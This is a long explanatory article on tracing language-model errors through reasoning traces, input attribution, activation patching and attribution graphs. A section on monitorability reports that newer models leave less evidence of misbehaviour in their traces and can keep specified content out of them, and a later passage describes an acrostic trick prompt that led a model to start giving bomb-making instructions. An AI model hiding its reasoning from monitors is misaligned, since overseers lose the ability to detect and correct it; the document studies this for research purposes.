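The ticket sum is grade-school maths, and on such questions these models mostly reached the right answer despite a planted mistake. But Jia and Mu used only questions the model had already got right, so it had a working method to fall back on. A model that writes 12 on its own and then answers £41 may not have one. If it misunderstood the ticket question, the misunderstanding could have produced both the 12 in the trace and the 41 in the answer. For a real failure, the informative edit is therefore to replace the wrong step with the right one.

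### Resampling a step

Planted errors are artificial, since no model would have written most of them. Resampling avoids the problem by using only text the model produces itself. The investigator runs the model many times from just before a step, then many times from just after it, and compares how often each set of runs reaches the original answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the difference the step's advantage:

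advantage(t) = V(after step t) − V(before step t)

V is the share of runs from that point that end in the original answer. It resembles the score that *Math-Shepherd* gives each step, but Du and colleagues always resample with the model that produced the trace, and they count runs that match the original answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose 10 of 50 runs from just before the ticket sum end at £41, and 48 of 50 do so once the model has written "3 × 12". The advantage is 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, and writing the 12 was the point where this run went wrong. Now suppose 47 of the first 50 had already ended at £41. The advantage would be only 0.02, which could mean either that the answer was already fixed before the sum or that the model writes 12 nearly every time and then depends on it. Du and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a logically indispensable step can have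 no advantage if the model was always going to write it.

Bogdan and colleagues tried to handle that case in *Thought Anchors* (2025) by comparing the original sentence only with replacements that differ in meaning. Du and colleagues object that a model that almost always writes the same thing produces too few such replacements to compare.

Chance alone can make a step appear to change V. With 50 runs, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and a trace can contain hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts in V and counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved V by more than 0.1. They tested small Qwen3 models on maths problems ranging from grade school to competition level. For the smallest model, with its extended "thinking" mode turned off, 1.8% of steps were consequential.

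Those few steps can look like all the others. In one trace, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and decided to check again, but this did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That remark exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then used judge models to test whether a reader could have picked out the important steps. They scored each judge on how well it ranked those steps above the others. Guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the resampling estimates are noisy. The best judge scored one-ninth of that maximum on problems from the main benchmarks. Models trained for the task did better on traces that ended in wrong answers, scoring 0.28 to 0.30, but scored only 0.065 to 0.10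 on traces that ended in right ones.

This is somewhat encouraging for anyone explaining errors, although the researchers suspect that part of the gap is spurious. In wrong traces, the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, and identifying that step is easy but explains very little about the error.

The same data give evidence about when mistakes happen. With thinking mode on, the smallest model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step onward in 61% of its traces. Only 12.4% of wrong answers were already the likely outcome at the start, while 59% became likely gradually. Without thinking mode, at most 3% of wrong answers were likely from the start. These models therefore commit early much less often when they are wrong than when they are right, so there is more reason to examine the trace of a failure than that of a success. However, a hard problem has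 many possible wrong answers, so a model may be bound to fail from the first step while the particular answer it will give is still undecided.

A hint can remove this dependence on the trace. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 everyday moral disputes, each with and without a hint favouring one verdict. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and only 15% with it. In the hinted traces that had no consequential step, even a sentence mentioning the hint made no difference to the outcome.

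### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a reasoning trace on its own is not an explanation. They set four conditions that a trace must meet to count as one. Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the result. The answer must depend on the reasoning, not on some other factor. The trace must include every critical cause, though it need not record every internal calculation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound. They relax this last condition because a model can reason badly, and a faithful trace would then show the bad reasoning. They worry about misplaced trust, especially in high-stakes fields. Of the 35 recent papers on medical AI that they examined, 14 relied on traces as accounts of what the model was doing.

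A trace can be informative without meeting all these conditions if the model needed it to reach its answer. A model that can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results has to put them in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends checking traces for signs of intended misbehaviour but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will be missed. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models' traces tend to be faithful when the task requires a trace. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues report that monitors with access to the trace outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor.

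Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different uses for traces in mind. For monitoring, traces only need to contain clues that something is wrong often enough for a monitor to detect problems. To explain a particular error, the trace must correctly identify the cause in that case. Barez and colleagues themselves recommend keeping traces for monitoring and communication.

It is still unclear how much a trace's necessity guarantees. Jia and Mu's results support the reply on whether the answer depends on the trace, since Gemma and Llama followed their written steps most closely on the tasks they found hardest. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the reply, because traces tended to improve accuracy more in settings where the text was worse at showing when the answer had formed (a correlation of −0.42). But the link weakened when they compared ranks instead of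 raw values, and much of it came from one planning benchmark. Both findings can also be true, since a model may need its trace and still write the answer down long after the answer has formed.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes treating necessity as a matter of levels. It also separates process questions, about which steps the model took or what topics it considered, from influence questions, about why it gave the answer it did. Necessity helps a monitor much more with process questions. If the ticket order had forty lines, a model might have to write out the subtotals, and a wrong subtotal would be visible in the trace. But the length of the calculation would not make the model write down why it had taken the child price.

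### Models that need the trace less

If reasoning traces are informative because models need them, they will become less informative as models learn to work without them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that this is happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. AISI calls a system monitorable if people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

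The clearest measurement is of the maths that models can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took. The developers' own tests agree with the trend. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon.

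AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to. OpenAI had earlier reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling what they wrote while reasoning, and considered this good news. AISI tested only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. Models still struggled to keep content out over traces of tens of thousands of words, and AISI considers monitoring useful where a task requires long reasoning.

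A result about one model's traces may therefore not hold for its successor. Earlier models had to write out steps to solve a half-hour problem, so an investigator looking into a mistake could edit or resample those steps. A model like Astra may make the mistake without writing any steps, which leaves the investigator only the prompt and the network to examine.

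## Attributing a wrong output to parts of the input

An investigator who has a network's parameters can calculate how strongly each input token pushed the model towards its wrong output. These scores form a saliency map, usually displayed as a heatmap with red for tokens that pushed towards the output and blue for tokens that pushed away from it. The input includes whatever the model had already written. In the ticket example, a map for the token "12" would cover the price list, the question and the "3 ×" just before it.

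### Gradients and masking

The simplest score uses the gradient. Each token enters the network as an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output's logit would change if the numbers in that embedding changed slightly. The size of the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the logit. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and sums the products, giving a score whose sign indicates the direction.

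Both scores can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for having no input, such as a black image or embeddings full of zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance:

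IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the output to explain, i is one of the input numbers, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

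Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from their baselines, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

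An investigator can also mask one token, run the model again and record how much the output changes. This is a direct counterfactual test, but it takes a separate run for every token, and agents often work with inputs of more than 10,000 tokens. The masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output could change for that reason alone.

### Passing relevance back through the network

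Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, scores all the tokens in a single pass from the output back to the input. It treats the output's score as a quantity of relevance to share out. Each unit in the network passes its relevance back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. If a unit's value of 10 is the sum of contributions of 7 and 3 from two other units, those units receive 70% and 30% of its relevance. The relevance in every layer is meant to add up to the logit of the prediction (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025).

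Attention heads make this harder because they multiply numbers together, and there is no natural way to divide a product among its factors. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models, gives each factor half of the relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong, using the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The programs always produce the same output, so the relevances differ only because of the order of the multiplications. Masking gives every number a score of 24 in both programs, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

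An older version, CP-LRP, sends relevance only through the information that attention heads bring forward, not through the attention weights that determine where that information comes from. On film reviews classified by BERT, an early language model, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed with masking better than AttnLRP did.

### The horse and the source tag

LRP helped to expose a well-known fault in an image classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of model on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models were good at recognising horses. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the older model's heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag with copyright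 text. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers then edited the pictures and confirmed that the older model was relying on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older model much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer switched from car to horse.

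Inspecting heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to group similar ones. This revealed a fault that people had missed. The neural network was recognising some aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

A tag in the corner of a horse picture obviously should not affect the answer. But the model might reasonably use any word or price in the ticket question, so a heatmap of that question would be much harder to judge by eye.

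### Maps that do not depend on the model

A heatmap can also look convincing when it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains what a network has learned should change as a result. Maps from plain gradients did, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same.

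Another test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training, also highlights plausible parts.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, because both methods multiply by the input. But the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Someone who looked only at the strength of the colours could miss this change. The sign matters when explaining an error because it shows whether a token pushed the model towards the mistake or away from it.

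*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation also passed on specially constructed tasks with several objects in each image. Its earlier failures may therefore be due as much to the test images as to the method. Passing doesn't prove that a map is right either, since nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

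### What a score cannot tell you

People often use a feature's score to guess what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can be no better than random guessing for any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and another popular method, SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have on its own.

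The proof relies on the fact that integrated gradients depends on the network's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, whereas the user wants to know what happens close to the input. If the class of networks is flexible enough, it contains a network with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. The output of one network might therefore rise with a feature while the output of another falls, even though the feature has a score of +1.8 in both. Suppose a rule based on the score correctly identifies rising networks at least 90% of the time. The same rule will wrongly label some falling network "rising" about 90% of the time, so it does no better than ignoring the score and guessing "rising" at random 90% of the time.

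This is a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying the features that affected it most. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

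The theorem doesn't apply to AttnLRP because AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance exactly and so isn't complete, but this is not evidence that its scores are better predictors.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses a proof checked in the Lean language to show a limit on feature rankings. If two features are strongly correlated, two equally good models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. This is a problem for developers who want an explanation to hold after they retrain a model, but it matters less for explaining a single error by one fixed network.

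### Why "12" instead of "17"

Most of these methods explain why an output got a high score. For an error, it is more useful to know why the model preferred the wrong token to the right one. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution map usually gives most weight to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "walking". The important word was "stop" when they compared these two verbs, and "dog" when they compared "barking" with "crying".

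Contrastive attribution applies a method such as integrated gradients or LRP to the difference between two logits:

Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(correct token)

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as evidence that the next token should be a price. At a temperature of 1, the wrong token is e^Δ times as likely as the correct one. Suppose the difference between "12" and "17" in the ticket sum is 2.0, which makes "12" about 7.4 times as likely. With invented numbers, it might divide up like this:

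| Part of the input | Contribution to logit("12") − logit("17") |
|---|---|
| Child price | +1.8 |
| Adult price | −0.6 |
| Question | +0.5 |
| Everything else | +0.3 |
| Total | +2.0 |

The child price favoured the mistake most, and the adult price counted against it too weakly. The question's positive score is suspicious, because a question about three adults should favour 17. The model may have misunderstood the question. But the child price would probably score highly under all three accounts of the error. Even a model that had already settled on 41 would need a 12 for its sum, and the price list is the obvious source.

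Deleting the child price would not necessarily reduce the difference to 0.2, because the effect of one part of the input usually depends on the others, and the scores only have to add up to the total. To measure the effect of deleting it, an investigator has to run the model again without it. The scores also depend on the alternative chosen, so comparing "12" with "5", the booking fee, would give different ones.

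Yin and Neubig tested whether such maps help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and had to say which one GPT-2 was more likely to have chosen. GPT-2 had chosen wrongly in half the cases.

| Explanation shown | All cases | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
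| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |

The contrastive maps helped a little overall, but when GPT-2 was wrong, people who had them predicted correctly only slightly more often than chance. Although predicting a mistake differs from explaining one, a map that made the fault obvious should have helped more.

### 926 failures on four benchmarks

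In April 2026, Tan and colleagues published a much larger test of contrastive attribution on errors. They collected 926 failures by models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The failures on the maths and programming benchmarks came from Qwen3-0.6B, and those on the agent benchmark came from Qwen3-4B. They turned off the models' extended thinking mode for all but the agent tasks to make the errors easier to trace.

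| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Maths problems | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

A clean case needed a wrong token and a correct alternative. The researchers identified the wrong token using the judge models and human checks described earlier. At least two of the four judges chose exactly the same token in 56% of MATH failures and 74% of IFEval failures. Counting choices up to three tokens apart as agreement raised the rate to between 87% and 89% on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2.

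To find the alternative token, they looked through the model's ten most likely tokens at that point and took the highest-ranked one that would lead back toward a correct answer. If there wasn't one, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token themselves. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Smaller differences could have come from rounding in the calculations.

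They then calculated AttnLRP scores and sorted the clean cases into three groups: those where the heatmap of the input revealed the problem, those where the problem was visible only in a graph of how relevance moved through the layers, and those that stayed unexplained. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap was enough in most cases, but a substantial share of the MATH errors remained unexplained even with the graph.

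One of those errors came after the model had written "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4". The next digit should have been 1, since the value is about 1.415, but the model ranked 0 higher. The model has to calculate the correct digit and can't copy it from the input, so a map of which input parts influenced the output reveals little about the error. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors may require following individual neurons.

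### Underweighted tokens

The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. In one IFEval case, a user asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. In its heatmap, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas for the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did.

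Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was also common, particularly in programming and agent tasks. One EvalPlus task was to list the even digits between a and b, where a could be the larger number. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop at a instead of the smaller number. The heatmap showed a high score for "(a" in the function's first line, which the model seems to have copied.

The finding about underweighted tokens is weaker than it looks, because the researchers only kept cases where the model clearly preferred the wrong token. The evidence for the right token was therefore outweighed in every case. To show that a token had too little weight, they need a standard for how much would have been enough. The larger model provides one in the comma example, and the researchers made similar comparisons across IFEval. When a larger model corrected an error, the instruction, the task description and the answer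 so far all pushed towards the correct token. Some of this is unavoidable, because the scores roughly follow the logit difference, which has to fall when the model corrects the error. Where the change occurred is more informative. The instruction went from slightly favouring the mistake in the smallest model to opposing it in the larger ones.

The masking test described earlier, in which Tan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring tokens first, shows that the scores do identify tokens the mistake depended on. Across 60 failures, stopping the mistake required hiding an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. Plain gradients failed to stop it in a few cases. But the test counted any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token was also wrong. It also removed only tokens that favoured the mistake, so it couldn't show whether giving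 more weight to a neglected instruction would have prevented the mistake.

Evidence from a diffusion model also suggests that wrong answers do not always come from giving the relevant facts too little weight. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) studied a small model of this kind, which fills in its text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The model had to answer logic questions by linking a chain of facts while ignoring irrelevant ones. The researchers used a version of integrated gradients to test whether its wrong answers came from relying on the irrelevant facts. In 69 failures, support for the wrong answer was concentrated on the facts the model had cited in its output. Where the cited facts differed from those in the correct chain, the scores for the two sets were indistinguishable.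 The scores therefore gave no sign that the model had overlooked the right facts. The researchers had excluded another 145 of the 500 outputs because those outputs matched neither the correct nor the incorrect option.

### Following one mistake through the layers

When the heatmap gave no explanation, Tan and colleagues built a graph from the model's activations. Each node is one token position at one layer, and its score is the relevance of all the activations there. The links show how much relevance passes between positions from one layer to another. To keep the graph readable, they dropped nodes with very low scores and kept only the strongest links that together account for 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers. The graph is coarser than the graphs of individual features that Anthropic's researchers made for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the method works on much longer inputs.

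Their main example is a prompt that asks for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. It then continues, "First repeat the request above word for word without change". Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. The next token should have been the opening brackets of its answer, but the model wrote "First". The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the brackets, which made "First" about 190 times as likely.

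In the heatmap, "First" in the prompt scored strongly in favour of the mistake, and the brackets scored strongly against it. In the graph, both scores grew at similar rates through the early layers. At layer 16 of 28, the score for the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook the score for "First", partly because of the words "brackets such as". "First" then contributed heavily at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets at layers 22 and 24. The contributions from "First" added up to more, and the model made the mistake.

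The graph shows when the wrong token became the top prediction, but not why. In the prompt, "First" comes straight after the request, so the model may simply have kept copying past the point where it should have stopped. An investigator could check this without access to the model's internals by starting the sentence after the request with a different word. If the model then wrote the new word, the copying explanation would be much more convincing.

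The researchers also looked for patterns across the graphs of 23 failures that the heatmaps hadn't explained, but the failures did not fall into clear types. The largest changes in the balance between context and built-in bias usually came late, mostly between layers 20 and 26. The researchers therefore suggest focusing error correction on the last six to eight layers, though they did not test this. The average relevance at the final token position also grew from 0.66 at the start of the network to 18.85 at the end, so one would expect the largest changes to come late anyway.

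### Errors that are not in one token

Most of the 926 failures never reached the attribution stage. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures dropped out because no correct alternative was found. The clean cases are therefore mostly errors that a single different token would have fixed, and attribution may work worse on the rest. The number of clean cases is also unclear. The percentages work out to about 145 from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but an appendix refers to "all 57 clean failure traces" from the same three benchmarks.

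Classifying the results also required judgement. Before discussing the definitions, two annotators agreed on whether the heatmap or the graph explained a failure in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They agreed on the type of pattern, such as underweighted relevant tokens, in 39% to 58%. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for the first question (34 cases) and 83% for the second (24 cases). The choice of alternative seems to have mattered less. When the researchers tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

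Many errors build up gradually. If a model calculates a forty-line ticket order and slightly misinterprets the discount rules in several places, there may be no single token to replace. Tan and colleagues propose comparing whole phrases or steps as future work. Other methods already score longer stretches of text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes one for models that take both images and text. The method calculates how much each token contributed to every later token, then follows these contributions through the written reasoning, so it can trace a whole answer back to the input, including evidence that affected the answer only through an intermediate step.

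In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide a trace into units and estimate how much each one affects the probability of the units after it. Their method, AttriCoT, does not use the network's internals, and the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than the alternatives they tried. For the forty-line order, a method like this could show which subtotals the final price depended on. It would give an important subtotal a high score whether or not it was correct, so someone would still have to check the arithmetic.

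## Tracing an error through the network's components

Input attribution can show that the child price pushed the model towards "12", but not what the network did with that price. To find out, researchers examine the components between input and output: attention heads, individual MLP neurons, and features, which are patterns of activity they extract from the neurons. They can change one component and rerun the model, or map how the components influenced one another in a single run.

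### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching needs a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted run, in which the same model answers incorrectly. Suppose the model handles the ticket question correctly for four adults but writes "12" for three. The investigator first runs the four-adult prompt and saves the activations. They then run the three-adult prompt and record the difference between the logits of the right and wrong prices. Finally, they run the three-adult prompt again and overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the token just before the price, with its saved value. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

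The score is the share of the logit difference that the copied activation restores:

share restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ is logit("17") − logit("12"), so it is positive when the right price has the higher logit. Suppose Δ is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 after patching. Patching this one head then restores (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 60% of the difference, enough to give "17" the higher logit. The investigator repeats the patched run for every other component that might matter.

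Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Slaying the Hydra* that if a corrupted activation spoils the clean run, the right answer needed that component, whereas a clean activation that repairs the corrupted run was sufficient to bring back the right answer.

Researchers usually write two prompts that differ in a single word. A real failure comes with only one prompt, so the investigator has to find a similar one that the model gets right. There may not be one, since a model that fails for three adults may well fail for four. If only a larger change helps, such as listing the prices in the opposite order, the tokens no longer line up, and an activation saved at the position of "17" would be inserted at the position of "12". An agent's log can run to thousands of tokens, with no obvious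 word to change.

### Backup components

An important component can also get a low score. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A group of attention heads copies the right name forward. Other heads do little while that group is working, but take over if someone disables it.

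The counterfactual test has the same weakness here as in the Dallas example, where the model had two routes to "Austin". When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group of heads separately in GPT-2, the primary heads, which were performing the task, scored only 0.14, while the backup heads scored 0.74. They then repeated the test while holding later components at their original values so they could not compensate. The primary heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

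An investigator rarely knows in advance which components are backups, and testing every combination would take too many runs. JuntaLearner, a method from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, learns which sets of heads are worth testing together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. The researchers compared it with patching one head at a time on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. One score measured how much removing the top-ranked heads hurt performance on the task, with extra weight on small groups of heads. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model, and single-head patching averaged 0.64.

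So single-head patching can rank components badly in a particular circuit, as in GPT-2, and still do nearly as well as JuntaLearner on average. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in its worst case when the score also subtracted damage to other tasks (0.21 against 0.12). On Llama, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching on the slowest task. Holding all the later heads fixed during training, the direct remedy for backups, lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. These results all concern circuits for tasks the models can do, such as adding two-digit numbers, and the circuits behind their mistakes might have more or fewer backups.

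### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the route from the input to one output token in a single run, without requiring a clean prompt. The route passes through features that people can often interpret. Individual neurons are hard to use for this because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build these graphs. They first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, although the researchers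 had excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement for that prompt. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, from the original model's run. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. Each link, or edge, in the graph has a weight:

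A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is its effective weight on the target t, summed over all the direct paths between them. If a "child ticket" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes "12", it contributes 2.0. Another feature might contribute −0.5 and an error node 0.3, for a total input of 1.8. The researchers can then trace the "child ticket" feature back to its own sources in the same way, but not the error node, because it has no inputs and no interpretation.

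Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, either directly or through other nodes. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label each remaining feature by inspecting text that activates it, and group similar features by hand. The "Texas" features in the Dallas example are one such group.

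The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by intervening on that model, as in the swap of Texas for California. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that outside researchers can use to make such graphs for popular open-weights models.

### Mistakes traced to their features

Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to answer when it recognises a name, and this has produced at least one natural error that researchers could trace. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

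In the Batson run, the model's "can't answer" features were active and its "known answer" features were not. In the Karpathy run, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. This supports the diagnosis that recognising the name had switched off the refusal. The experiment doesn't explain why the model chose that paper, but the researchers suggest it was a reasonable guess, since both Karpathy and the paper are associated with deep learning.

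The same experiments gave unexpected results. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

They also traced how the model worked backwards from a user's suggested answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user had suggested 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the model reported 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the model away from 0.8. In a comparison case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, which it can do. The graph for that case showed a real calculation, and a false hint didn't change the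 final answer.

Some errors happen because a feature stays inactive. In one trick prompt, the first letters of four words spelled "bomb", and the user asked how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions and only then refused. The graph showed that the model had assembled the word letter by letter without representing its meaning, but not why it continued after writing the word. The researchers guessed that it had failed to combine the word with the request to make something. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general "bomb" features raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most.

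Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, examined why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. They studied neurons instead of learned features, using descriptions of every neuron in the model from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The neurons active on this question included some associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and when the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model answered correctly. Both associations could explain the error, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September after 8 September. But if the model gave the two answers similar probabilities, suppressing other neurons might also have corrected it. Comparing 9.12 with 9.8 would help to separate the two associations, since 9.12 is a plausible verse number but not the date of the attacks.

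### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the graphs covered only a small part of what the model did.

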